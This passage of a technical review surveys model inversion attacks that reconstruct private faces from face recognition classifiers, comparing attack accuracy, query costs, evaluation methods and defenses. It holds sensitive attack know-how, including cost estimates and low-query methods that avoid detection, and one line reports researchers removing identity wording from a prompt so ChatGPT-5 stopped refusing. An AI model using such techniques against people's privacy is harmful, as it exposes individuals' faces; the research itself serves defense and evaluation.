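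LOKT, proposed by Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), trains surrogates instead. They first tried training a surrogate on public photographs labeled by the target classifier. The classifier assigned hardly any photographs to some people, and an attack on the surrogate reached only 5.9% accuracy.

LOKT's generator produces a face for a requested person, the target classifier labels it, and a local classifier learns from that label. The generator then learns from the local classifier to produce the requested person more reliably, which gradually balances the training set. In the same test, this raised accuracy to 42.1%. The full attack trains three more local classifiers on 500,000 labeled faces and runs PLG-MI's white-box search against them.

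The next table compares attacks on a 64-pixel face.evoLVe network trained on CelebA. P2I, from *Prediction Exposes Your Face* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), trains a network to turn the classifier's scores directly into StyleGAN latent vectors.

| Attack | Access | Public CelebA | Public FFHQ | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | White-box | 99% | 94% | *Prediction Exposes Your Face* |
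| KED-MI | White-box | 82% | 48% | Kahla and colleagues |
| P2I | Scores | 83% | 50% | *Prediction Exposes Your Face* |
| RLBMI | Scores | 79% | 41% | *Prediction Exposes Your Face* |
| BREPMI | Labels | 76% | 46% | Kahla and colleagues |
| LOKT | Labels | 94% | 62% | Nguyen and colleagues |

Limited access to the classifier doesn't consistently make the prior gap more harmful to an attack. BREPMI lost 30 points when the public data changed to FFHQ, slightly less than white-box KED-MI. LOKT and PLG-MI share a search method, but LOKT lost 32 points and PLG-MI only 5. The difference is smaller in odds, which fell by a factor of about 9 for LOKT and 6 for PLG-MI.

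FFHQ can even improve an attack when the alternative public set is narrow. BREPMI's accuracy on PubFig83 rose from 66% to 80% with FFHQ, because the public part of PubFig83 shows only 33 people.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a ResNet-152 with 128-pixel inputs, using CelebA for both public and private data. LOKT reached 70.6% and BREPMI 50.3%, each about 21 points below its result for a 64-pixel network of the same type. The larger images may not be the only reason for the drop, since this classifier recognized just 86% of held-out photographs.

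Both attacks need at least one generated face with the target's label, which is harder to find when the classifier covers thousands of people. *From Head to Tail* therefore tried a label-only version of SMILE on the people whom random faces matched most often, who are probably easier to recover than people chosen at random. With FFHQ as public data, the attack reached 24% to 27% against the VGGFace2 ResNet-50 using 2,500 queries, and 31% to 37% using 20,000.

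### What the queries cost

Commercial face recognition costs at least $0.001 per query, according to *From Head to Tail*. The table applies that price to an attack on 50 people.

| Attack | Queries shared by all targets | Further queries per person | Cost for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 100,000 | 20,000 | $1,100 |
| RLBMI | None | 80,000 | $4,000 |
| CG-MI | None | About 80,000 | $4,000 |
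| SMILE | 2,500 | 1,000 | $53 |
| P2I | 130,000 | None | $130 |
| BREPMI | None | About 60,000 | $3,000 |
| LOKT | 12.66 million | None | $12,660 |

Liu and colleagues don't report how many queries CG-MI makes in total. Their settings imply 60,000 queries for eight runs of 300 rounds with 25 faces per round, plus 20,000 to test 200 candidates under 100 transformations each.

The other counts are also approximate. Kahla and colleagues reported that BREPMI uses 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, while Nguyen and colleagues counted about 18 million for what appear to be the same 300 targets, or 60,000 each. The stopping rule may explain much of the difference, since BREPMI stops only after 1,000 rounds without progress, which take 32,000 queries.

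LOKT needs fewer queries per person as the number of targets grows, but it still needs many in total. When *Prediction Exposes Your Face* capped the number of queries, LOKT's accuracy against face.evoLVe fell from 94% to 60%.

Limits on queries per minute and the risk of detection may constrain an attacker more than money does. A long search for one person sends many nearly identical faces, which a provider could notice. SMILE's 1,000 queries per person would be harder to spot than RLBMI's 80,000.

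### Which realistic attackers researchers have tested

At 224 pixels, limited-access attacks have results mainly with FFHQ:

| Access | Same-distribution public data | FFHQ | MetFaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Apparently untested | CG-MI 65–91%, SMILE 64–81% | CG-MI 24–59% |
| Labels | Apparently untested above 128 pixels | BREPMI and LOKT 33–51% | Apparently untested |

The label-only range includes *MIBench*'s results, and the ranges for CG-MI cover several target networks. By the usual measure of attack accuracy, an attacker with access to the scores, a downloaded generator and a few thousand dollars is therefore a realistic threat to a 224-pixel classifier that identifies 500 to 1,000 people. The evidence is weaker for classifiers of 8,631 people, where the cheapest attack succeeded for about two-thirds of the targets with FFHQ.

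Label-only attacks may have scored low because BREPMI and LOKT used small generators at this image size, rather than because a label reveals little. On the same CelebA classifier, BREPMI reached 38.5%, while CG-MI reached 32.8% with a small generator and access to the classifier's scores. BREPMI's method would also work with StyleGAN2, but neither Kahla and colleagues nor the later comparisons tested that combination.

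As with PPA, there are no same-distribution results, so we don't know how much using FFHQ at 224 pixels weakens the attack. The tests also don't include a commercial service with many enrolled faces, where rate limits and monitoring would apply.

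## Whether a high attack score means a recognizable person

Attack accuracy relies on the evaluation classifier to reject reconstructions that only exploit quirks of the target model. But both models learn the same task from the same private photographs, so they can pick up the same shortcuts. If a beard and a certain hairline are enough to distinguish one actor from the other 529 people in FaceScrub, either model may identify any face with those two features as that actor.

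The evaluation classifier also has to assign each reconstruction to one of 530 people. A reconstruction can look more like the target than like the other 529 and still not look enough like the target to be recognized.

Ho and colleagues, whose paper the computer vision conference CVPR accepted for its 2026 Findings track, compare these false positives to adversarial examples. In a Type II adversarial example, a change too small for people to notice alters the classifier's label. In a Type I example, the picture changes so much that people see something else, but the label stays the same. Let $x$ be a private photograph of person $c$, $\hat{x}$ a reconstruction, $T$ the target classifier's label and $h$ the label an ideal observer would give. Then

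$$T(\hat{x}) = T(x) = c, \qquad h(\hat{x}) \neq h(x)$$

describes both a Type I example and a false positive. The match follows from the definitions, so it doesn't explain what misled the classifier. A face with half of the target's features fits the formula, and so does a face with a misleading pattern that people can't see.

### How often false positives transfer

Adversarial examples made for one network often mislead others trained on similar data. To see whether false positives do the same, Ho and colleagues ran reconstructions that didn't show the right person through separate classifiers. For comparison, they assigned each of a random set of FFHQ portraits a random identity from the private dataset.

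| Attack and target | Separate classifier | Failed reconstructions labeled as the target | Random portraits labeled as the assigned person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-18 (FaceScrub) | Inception-v3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| PPA, ResNet-18 (FaceScrub) | MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 (CelebA) | FaceNet112 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

A separate classifier therefore catches few of these failures. Even MaxViT, whose design is very different from a ResNet's, accepted about three-quarters of them.

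Ho and colleagues conclude that many false positives contain adversarial features, but comparing them with random portraits doesn't establish this. PPA starts from faces that already score highly for the target, so even its failures may share the target's sex, age and hair color, which random portraits often don't. The high transfer rates could therefore come from partial likeness as well as from invisible patterns. A fairer comparison would use the FFHQ portraits that an unrelated face recognition network ranks as most similar to the target.

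### Gemini as a judge

Ho and colleagues rescored the 27 set-ups by having the multimodal model Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. They instructed the model to allow for aging, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

Gemini never trained on the task of sorting faces into the target's classes, so it should be less likely to share the target's shortcuts. It also made few mistakes with real photographs:

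| Pairs shown to Gemini | "Yes" for the same person | "Yes" for different people |
|---|---|---|
| Real FaceScrub photographs | 93.8% | 4.4% |
| Real CelebA photographs | 94.9% | 8.3% |
| Reconstructions, with people's verdicts as the reference | 95.2% | 22.9% |

The last row compares Gemini's judgments with those of people. Four people rated each of 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three raters agreed. The percentages show that Gemini accepted 59 of the 62 images that people accepted and 35 of the 153 that they rejected. In total, Gemini accepted 94 of these images, about 50% more than the human raters did.

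Gemini is thus more lenient with reconstructions than with real photographs, so its results on real pairs overstate its reliability here. The check probably also overstates Gemini's agreement with people, because it leaves out the 85 images on which the raters were divided.

Gemini still did better than the standard method. In another comparison with human judgments, it accepted 15.1% of the images that people had rejected, while the evaluation classifier accepted 43.7%.

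The acceptance rate changed little with the choice of reference photographs or Gemini version. For PPA against a ResNet-18, Gemini 2.0 accepted 28.4% of the reconstructions and Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.1%. Across random selections of reference photographs, the rate averaged 27.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Rewording the question had a larger effect, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

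ChatGPT-5 refused to do this task for more than three-quarters of the real FaceScrub pairs. After Ho and colleagues removed the identity-related wording from the prompt, it accepted 95.2% of the matching pairs and 5.6% of the non-matching pairs, close to Gemini's results.

### How 28% becomes 91%

In the PPA test on the ResNet-18, the private images came from FaceScrub and the public ones from FFHQ. Gemini accepted 28.37% of the reconstructions. The evaluation classifier passed 94.58% of those, and also 90.09% of the ones that Gemini rejected. Its attack accuracy was therefore

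$$0.2837 \times 0.9458 + 0.7163 \times 0.9009 = 0.2683 + 0.6453 = 0.9136$$

which matches the reported 91.4%. About 71% of the apparent successes ($0.6453/0.9136$) were images that Gemini had rejected.

Passing the standard test barely changes the chance that Gemini will accept a reconstruction. Gemini accepts 28.4% of all reconstructions and 29.4% ($0.2683/0.9136$) of those that pass.

Gemini's own errors affect the 28% figure. Let $p$ be the true share of matches, $a$ the rate at which Gemini accepts true matches, and $b$ the rate at which it accepts other images. The share it accepts overall is $s = ap + b(1-p)$, so

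$$p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

$p$ is about 27% with the error rates for real FaceScrub photographs and about 8% with the error rates from the human check. The lower estimate is doubtful because the human check pooled ten set-ups, and $b$ clearly varies between them. In one set-up Gemini accepted only 1.6% of all reconstructions, so $b$ there can't be much higher than 1.6%. But both corrections lower the estimate, so Gemini's mistakes are unlikely to explain why it accepted so much less than 91%.

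Two evaluation methods can also give similar overall scores but disagree about individual images. When KED-MI attacked a 64-pixel VGG16 using FFHQ as public data, the standard score was 42.5% and Gemini's was 38.1%. But the evaluation classifier passed 44.3% of the images Gemini accepted and 41.3% of those Gemini rejected, so the two methods often counted different images as successes.

Gemini's scores also change which attacks and targets look worst. By the standard method, PPA scored lower against a MobileNet-V2 than against the ResNet-18 (83.4% compared with 91.4%), but Gemini accepted more of the MobileNet-V2 reconstructions (47.2% compared with 28.4%). Against VGG16 networks trained on CelebA, label-only BREPMI scored 80.9% by the standard method and white-box PLG-MI scored 98.7%, but their Gemini scores were almost equal, at 72.9% and 73.7%.

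### The prior gap with Gemini as judge

The standard score can make an attack look less sensitive to its public data than it is. The table compares how many percentage points each attack loses under the two methods when the public data changes. The first five rows are for 64-pixel CelebA classifiers, and the last is for a 224-pixel FaceScrub classifier.

| Attack | Target classifier | Change of public data | Loss by standard score | Share accepted by Gemini | Loss by Gemini's score |
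|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | IR-152 | CelebA to FFHQ | 27.1 | 66.7% to 37.7% | 29.1 |
| KED-MI | VGG16 | CelebA to FFHQ | 30.7 | 69.5% to 38.1% | 31.5 |
| LOMMA | IR-152 | CelebA to FFHQ | 12.7 | 79.8% to 44.9% | 34.9 |
| LOMMA | VGG16 | CelebA to FFHQ | 27.1 | 79.9% to 55.3% | 24.7 |
| PLG-MI | VGG16 | CelebA to FFHQ | 10.1 | 73.7% to 48.5% | 25.3 |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18 | FFHQ to MetFaces | 23.4 | 34.5% to 1.6% | 32.9 |

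By Gemini's score, the CelebA-to-FFHQ losses range from 25 to 35 points, compared with 10 to 31 by the standard score. The two attacks that had seemed least affected, PLG-MI and LOMMA against IR-152, lose as much as the others. PLG-MI is also no longer an outlier in odds of success, which fall by a factor of 3.0 instead of 9.9, while the factors for the other four low-resolution rows range from 3.2 to 4.8.

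Switching IF-GMI from FFHQ to MetFaces cuts its odds of success by a factor of about 33 when measured by Gemini's score, compared with 9 by the standard score. The standard score fell from 95.9% to 72.5%, but Gemini accepted almost none of the MetFaces reconstructions.

Gemini's 1.6% acceptance rate is lower than its 4.4% rate for real photographs of different people, so it may have rejected some faces because they looked painted, whatever their features. The human check probably included some MetFaces reconstructions, but Ho and colleagues pooled them with the rest, so it can't show whether this happened. A better-performing run, like the one in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, might also have a higher acceptance rate. Still, IF-GMI appears to close the gap between photographs and paintings largely because of a score that Gemini's results contradict.

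Gemini accepted 36% to 80% of the reconstructions from undefended 64-pixel face classifiers, and 27% to 47% from 224-pixel ones when the public data was FFHQ. But half of the 64-pixel set-ups used CelebA for both public and private images. With FFHQ as public data, the 64-pixel range is 36% to 55%. Much of the difference then disappears, so these results don't show that high resolution makes attacks fail.

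The private data, attacks and target networks also differ between the two groups. All the 64-pixel targets were trained on CelebA and all the 224-pixel face classifiers on FaceScrub. In pairs of real photos, Gemini judged different people to be the same person more often for CelebA than for FaceScrub, which could raise the 64-pixel scores. Small faces also show less detail that could reveal a mismatch. The controlled resolution experiment outlined earlier could include Gemini as a judge if it received all the reconstructions at the same size.

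### An adversarially trained evaluation classifier

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues published a different test of the standard score. They trained a second evaluation classifier with the same architecture, Inception-v3, but used adversarial training, in which researchers alter each training image slightly to increase the classifier's error and then train the classifier on the altered image. No pixel value changed by more than about 3% of its range. This training discourages a classifier from using non-robust features, which people can't see.

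Smith and colleagues then scored the same saved reconstructions with both versions. The targets in the table are 224-pixel ResNet-152 networks attacked with standard PPA, some of which also had adversarial training.

| Private data | Target's training | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.81 |
| FaceScrub | Mildly adversarial | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.76 |
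| FaceScrub | Strongly adversarial | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.85 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 45.9% | 51.8% | 0.85 |
| CelebA | Mildly adversarial | 41.5% | 71.3% | 0.82 |
| CelebA | Strongly adversarial | 26.6% | 73.4% | 0.89 |

On FaceScrub, the targets rank in nearly opposite order under the two evaluators. The ordinary classifier leaks about twice as much as the strongly adversarially trained one by the standard score, but about half as much by the robust score.

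Lower accuracy at recognizing faces does not alone explain the robust evaluator's scores. On FaceScrub, it identified 93.3% of held-out photographs, compared with 96.9% for the standard evaluator. That difference is far smaller than the 36-point drop for the ordinary target. On CelebA, it was less accurate than the standard evaluator (83.4% compared with 91.2%) but gave the reconstructions higher scores.

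Smith and colleagues suggest that a standard evaluator can miss visible facial structure when the target model relies on robust features. The FaceNet distances only partly support this. On both datasets, mild adversarial training brought the reconstructions closer to the private photographs, as expected from the robust scores. Strong adversarial training left them further away than ordinary training did, even though their robust scores were far higher. FaceNet may also miss some robust features, so its distances can't be used to choose between the two evaluators.

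The objection to the standard evaluator also applies to the robust one, which was trained on the same private photographs and the same list of people as the targets. For the strongly trained FaceScrub target, the adversarial training also used the same maximum pixel change. The 90.1% could therefore mean that the reconstructions contain more of the person's visible features, or that the two networks share a different set of shortcuts. Adversarial training also doesn't directly address Type I examples, because it teaches a classifier to keep its label when an image changes slightly, not to reject a face that looks like somebody else. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator as ground truth.

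### Where the two papers agree

Both papers cast doubt on the high standard scores for undefended FaceScrub classifiers. For PPA against a ResNet-152 with FFHQ as public data, Ho and colleagues measured 86.8% by the standard score and 30.3% with Gemini. Smith and colleagues measured 82.3% with their standard evaluator and 46.3% with their robust one. Gemini's score and the robust evaluator's are further apart for IF-GMI, where the robust evaluator gave 75.4% for reconstructions from a ResNet-152 and Gemini gave 34.5% for those from a ResNet-18. The two teams attacked separately trained networks, so it isn't clear how much the two scores would differ on the same images.

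Gemini's task is also stricter because it must determine whether two faces belong to the same person, while both evaluation classifiers only pick the nearest person from a list. A rough likeness could therefore correctly pass a classifier and still fail Gemini. That likeness may be enough for an attacker who wants to know which of 530 known people a class represents, but an attacker who wants to learn an unknown person's face needs a closer one.

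Ho and colleagues argue that standard tests overstate leakage, while Smith and colleagues argue that they understate it. Both can be right, because the first argument is about images that an attack has already produced, and the second is partly about what a better attack could produce. With a better-tuned search, the robust score for the ordinary FaceScrub target rose from 46.3% to 76.4%, still below the 82.3% that the standard evaluator gave the untuned attack. The FaceNet distance fell from 0.81 to 0.71. On CelebA, the tuned attack's robust score of 66.2% was well above the original 45.9%. If the robust evaluator is right, the standard test therefore gave too high a figure for FaceScrub and too low a figure for CelebA.

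The published results can't resolve the largest disagreement. Ho and colleagues didn't test adversarially trained targets or 224-pixel CelebA classifiers, and Smith and colleagues didn't have people or a multimodal model judge their reconstructions. Showing Gemini and human raters the images that scored 43.0% with one evaluator and 90.1% with the other would directly test which score is closer to the truth.

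### What people recognize

Many user studies measure only which of two attacks people prefer. For P2I, Liu and colleagues showed 20 people five real photographs of each of 50 targets, with one reconstruction from P2I and one from RLBMI. Participants preferred P2I's image 74% of the time. In a similar study by Nguyen and colleagues, people preferred LOKT's images to BREPMI's 64% of the time. *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024), which proposes a defense, gave 300 people the same kind of forced choice, and the result agreed with attack accuracy. None of these tests measures how often people would recognize the target, because participants had to choose one image even if neither was a good likeness.

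Human preference can also differ sharply from attack accuracy. In the *MIBench* user study described earlier, participants picked black-box MIRROR's images 3% of the time, far less often than white-box MIRROR's, although the black-box version had higher attack accuracy.

*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* asked people a yes-or-no question instead. Mechanical Turk workers saw a reconstruction next to photographs of the target and decided whether they showed the same person. The study also scored the attack with Gemini 2.0 and a standard evaluation classifier, which allows a three-way comparison. These are the results for the four vision-language models fine-tuned on FaceScrub:

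| Target model | Standard evaluator | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 37.6% | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 14.6% | 47.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.2% | 32.0% | 54.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 25.1% | 55.1% | 53.4% |

Here the standard evaluator gave the lowest scores, the reverse of what Ho and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers. Standard evaluators therefore don't always inflate success rates. The reversal fits Ho and colleagues' explanation of false positives. A vision-language model generates a person's name as text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so its shortcuts may be less likely to cause false positives in the evaluator. But the attack's loss and search settings also differed from standard PPA, which could explain some of the reversal.

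The human scores are hard to interpret. They stayed between 53% and 57%, while Gemini's nearly doubled from lowest to highest and the standard evaluator's nearly tripled. The study had 4,240 participants, which equals eight reconstructions for each of the 530 people and suggests that only one participant judged each image. It reports no control pairs showing different people, so a real recognition rate of about 55% is hard to tell from careless answers split roughly evenly between yes and no.

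The high success rate in An and colleagues' user study of MIRROR is compatible with Gemini's low scores for PPA. Participants in the user study picked the target from a group of look-alikes, which is easier than confirming an identity, and the two evaluations used different attacks and targets.

In the *DiffMI* user study, ten participants judged whether a reconstruction matched the target and also tried to find the target in a pool of candidates, as a witness might. *DiffMI* works from leaked embeddings, so a study of classifier attacks would have to repeat this design with reconstructions from classifiers. It would also need look-alikes as control pairs and several raters for each image, and it should preferably use private photographs of people who aren't famous. Raters who know the celebrities in FaceScrub may recognize from memory a face that a stranger couldn't match to a photograph.

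## What the classifier contributes, and what defenses change

Whether PPA finds the right person depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. Smith and colleagues ran standard PPA with the same FFHQ generator against 13 ResNet-152 classifiers, all trained on FaceScrub but by different methods. Attack accuracy ranged from 5.8% to 82.3%, compared with about 0.2% expected from random faces.

### Training on 2% of the pixels

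Torp and colleagues tested how much of each photograph a classifier must be trained on before an attacker can invert the classifier. They removed 97.8% of the pixels from every FaceScrub image, which left about 1,100 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, roughly as many as in a 33 by 33 image. They then trained a ResNet-152 on the remaining pixels.

To choose the pixels, they first trained a network with an extra layer that multiplies each pixel by a weight. A penalty pushed the weights of less useful pixels to zero. They then discarded that network, kept the positions of the surviving pixels, and trained a new network with all other positions blanked out. The same positions are kept in every photograph.

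| Training of the ResNet-152 | Accuracy on held-out photographs | PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| Whole images, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| 2.2% of the pixels | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |

The network whose training was stopped early is the fairer comparison because its accuracy on held-out photographs is similar. Relative to that baseline, removing nearly all the pixels lowered PPA's accuracy by only 4 points, and by 7 points with a ResNet-18.

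The result is plausible because neighboring pixels are usually similar, so 2% of the pixels can hold far more than 2% of the information about a face, especially when a network has picked the most useful ones. Whole photographs influenced that choice, but a single pattern shared by every image can't reveal much about any one person. The generator fills in the rest, including skin and hair at positions the classifier never received.

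The experiment also exposes a limit of some mathematical privacy guarantees, which put a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator of the training data. An unbiased estimator is a method whose guesses are correct on average, whatever the data are. The blanked-out pixels had no effect on the final network, so no unbiased estimator of them exists, and by this standard they are perfectly private. But an attacker with a generator is biased towards ordinary faces, which makes the missing parts easy to guess. Torp and colleagues suggest that guarantees covering biased estimators might be more useful here.

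### Memorizing photographs under the wrong names

In another experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the names in the training set, so that each class contained photographs of many different people. A ResNet-152 can fit such data only by memorizing it. The network predicted the assigned name for 99.6% of its training photographs and 0.1% of held-out ones.

PPA failed against the network trained on shuffled classes. The FaceNet distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph in its class averaged 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a normally trained network. Attack accuracy has no meaning in this test because a shuffled class doesn't correspond to a person.

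Torp and colleagues conclude that memorization doesn't by itself make a classifier vulnerable, but the evidence supports this only for PPA. PPA looks for a face that is typical of a class, and a shuffled class has no typical face. An attack designed to extract individual photographs might still recover some of them.

They also questioned whether reducing the statistical dependence between images and a classifier's internal features protects privacy. Researchers in this field usually measure that dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The BiDO defense penalizes HSIC, yet with its standard settings HSIC was slightly higher than in an undefended network. Other settings reduced HSIC from about 72 to below 10 in the first three of the network's four main blocks, but PPA still reached 81.5%.

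However, HSIC in the fourth block stayed at 72. That block computes its features from the third block's, so it can't contain more information about the image than the third block does. Since HSIC rises from 9 to 72 between them, it is not a reliable guide to information. The experiment is therefore better evidence against HSIC than against the idea that limiting information protects privacy.

### Robust features and leakage

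Torp and colleagues propose that leakage depends on which features a classifier uses. Robust features, such as the shape of a jaw, survive small changes to the pixels, while non-robust ones are invisible patterns that don't. A classifier can be accurate with either. Its gradients direct the search towards visible traits if it relies on robust features, and towards patterns that do little to make a face recognizable if it relies on non-robust ones.

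To test this, they measured robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a classifier still names correctly after an adversary has altered every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. They then fitted a regression to 18 classifiers, which were either undefended or protected by one of three defenses (MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, explained below):

$$\text{leakage} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{\text{clean}} + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

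Leakage is PPA's attack accuracy, $A_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the other terms are robust accuracies at three values of $\epsilon$. The regression explained 93% of the variation in leakage, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. Two ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub show this pattern. At $\epsilon = 0.0005$, about an eighth of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, the undefended network still classified 90% of photographs correctly, while the one with TL-DMI classified none correctly. PPA's attack accuracy was 88% against the undefended network and 19% against the one with TL-DMI.

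The formula has five coefficients but was fitted to only eighteen classifiers, and it fits less well elsewhere. The same regression explained 63% of the variation when the attack was IF-GMI. Smith and colleagues applied the published coefficients, from a version of the regression suited to percentages, to 32 classifiers trained with other defenses and methods. The pseudo-$R^2$, a comparable measure of fit, dropped from 0.95 to 0.32.

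They then refitted the formula to 16 classifiers with the original three defenses or none, and tested it on the other 32. The pseudo-$R^2$ on those 32 was 0.60 with standard PPA and the standard evaluator. With stronger attacks and the adversarially trained evaluator from the previous section, it rose to 0.74, and the typical error was 16 percentage points. The individual coefficients were unstable, however. Accuracy on unaltered photographs had almost no effect in the original regression but a large positive effect in most of the refits, and the coefficient for the smallest $\epsilon$ changed sign.

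Part of the improvement may come only from shortcuts that the robust evaluator shares with robust targets. Robustness and leakage do seem to be linked in general, but the formula can't replace testing a model with an attack.

### Training a classifier to use invisible features

A correlation doesn't show that non-robust features cause the lower leakage, so Torp and colleagues designed a training method to produce them on purpose. In anti-adversarial training, each step takes a photograph $x$ of person $y$ and picks another person $y'$ at random. An inner search finds a tiny change $\delta$ that moves the current classifier's answer towards $y'$. The classifier then learns to answer $y$ for the original photograph and $y'$ for the altered one:

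$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + \delta, y')\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the added term. The two pictures look identical to a person, so the classifier can meet both requirements only by using the invisible pattern. Ordinary adversarial training instead trains the classifier to output $y$ for both.

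The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, adding the term to five chosen at random. PPA's average accuracy was 84% against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against those with the added term. FaceNet distance rose by 0.43, so the effect also appears outside the evaluation classifier's scores. In the main tests, the method lowered accuracy on held-out photographs by about two points.

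Random assignment shows that the training term caused the drop, but not how. The classifier may hold less visible information about each person, or it may still hold that information but give the search useless gradients. Smith and colleagues tried stronger versions of PPA on such a network and recovered nothing more, which favors the first explanation without proving it. The protection also varies. Against a DenseNet-169 trained on CelebA with this method, IF-GMI still reached 39%, about half of the 82% it reached against the undefended version.

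Training this way makes the classifier extremely fragile. On FaceScrub, the main ResNet-152 classified only 12% of photographs correctly after changes of at most 0.00001 per pixel. Smith and colleagues treat the method as a tool for studying leakage, not as a practical defense.

### How the main defenses work

Most defenses tested at high resolution change how the owner trains the classifier.

| Defense | Change to the classifier | Intended effect |
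|---|---|---|
| MID | A bottleneck before the last layer, with a penalty on the information that passes through it | The scores reveal less about the image |
| BiDO | A penalty on dependence between images and internal features, and a reward for dependence between features and names | The features keep little beyond what identification needs |
| TL-DMI | Early layers keep weights learned from public images, and only later layers learn from private ones | Fewer weights hold private information |
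| Negative label smoothing | Training values above 1 for the right person and below 0 for everyone else | Overconfident scores mislead the search |
| RoLSS | No skip connection in the last stage | The search receives poorer gradients |
| Trap-MID | Hidden trigger patterns that produce a particular name | The search finds a trigger instead of a face |

A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to its output, which also gives gradients a shortcut back through the network. RoLSS removes one skip connection. Like negative label smoothing and Trap-MID, it mainly interferes with the attacker's search and isn't designed to remove information from the classifier.

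Other defenses alter the scores after the classifier computes them. These can help against an attacker who can only send queries, but an attacker who has the weights can skip that step.

### Defenses on an accurate classifier

The training-time defenses did little against the PPA attack in *MIBench*'s test of an accurate high-resolution classifier, a 224-pixel ResNet-152 trained on 100 people from FaceScrub. *MIBench* tested each defense at two settings.

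| Defense | Accuracy on held-out photographs | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.2% | 0.59 |
| MID | 96–97% | 99–100% | 0.52–0.53 |
| BiDO | 97–98% | 97–99% | 0.55–0.59 |
| Negative label smoothing | 96–97% | 95–97% | 0.52–0.56 |
| Transfer learning | 98% | 98–99% | 0.51–0.56 |
| Removing a skip connection | 96–97% | 86% | 0.71 |

Of the five defenses, only removing a skip connection made a clear difference. With the other four, the reconstructions were about as close to the private photographs as without a defense, or closer.

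Torp and colleagues got very different results with the same attack and type of network on all 530 people. PPA scored 88% without a defense, 39% with MID, 19% with TL-DMI and 16% with negative label smoothing.

*MIBench* attributes its result to the accuracy of the classifiers and argues that current defenses can't reduce leakage without making the classifier worse. This fits TL-DMI and negative label smoothing, which lowered accuracy by about five points in the tests with 530 people, but it doesn't fit MID. The MID network in those tests recognized 95.0% of held-out photographs, and PPA scored 39% against it. One of the benchmark's MID networks recognized 95.6%, and PPA scored 99%.

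The smaller number of people may also have made the benchmark's attack easier. The defenses also differ in strength. For negative label smoothing, the benchmark used factors of $-0.005$ and $-0.01$ in this test, but $-0.05$ at 64 pixels. A mild setting preserves accuracy but probably protects less.

Lower accuracy can't fully explain a defense's benefit either. The TL-DMI network correctly classified 91.1% of held-out photographs, almost the same as the undefended network that stopped training early, but PPA scored 16% against the TL-DMI network and 63% against the undefended one.

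### Attacks adapted to the defense

A defense can lower attack accuracy just by making one search method fail. Smith and colleagues checked for this by changing PPA's loss and step size while keeping the same generator and trained classifiers. The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 networks under standard PPA and under the best of three versions, including the standard one. Random erasing, a defense, blanks out part of each training image, and MixUp, a common training method, blends pairs of images and their labels.

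| Training method | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, best of three | CelebA, standard | CelebA, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
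| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Random erasing | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Negative label smoothing lowered the attack's accuracy on FaceScrub by 72 percentage points under standard PPA, but by only 28 points under the best search. Trap-MID's apparent benefit shrank from 42 points to 10 in the same comparison. The defended networks still contained information that standard PPA had failed to find.

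The defenses still have some effect on FaceScrub, where every defended network leaked less than the undefended one under the best search. The CelebA results are less encouraging. With either search, the attack scored higher against MID's network than against the undefended one. It scored very low against RoLSS's network, but that network recognized only 54% of held-out photographs.

The best-of-three figures slightly overstate the attacker's success, because the researchers used the evaluation classifier to pick the best version for each network. A real attacker couldn't do that, but could run all three and keep every result.

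The same changes helped IF-GMI against only 3 of the 13 FaceScrub networks, including the one defended with negative label smoothing, where its accuracy rose from 9% to 53%. Against the undefended network, the two altered versions lowered IF-GMI's accuracy from 98% to 91% and 78%. On CelebA, the changes barely affected the result for negative label smoothing. The defense may work better there, or none of the three searches may have suited it.

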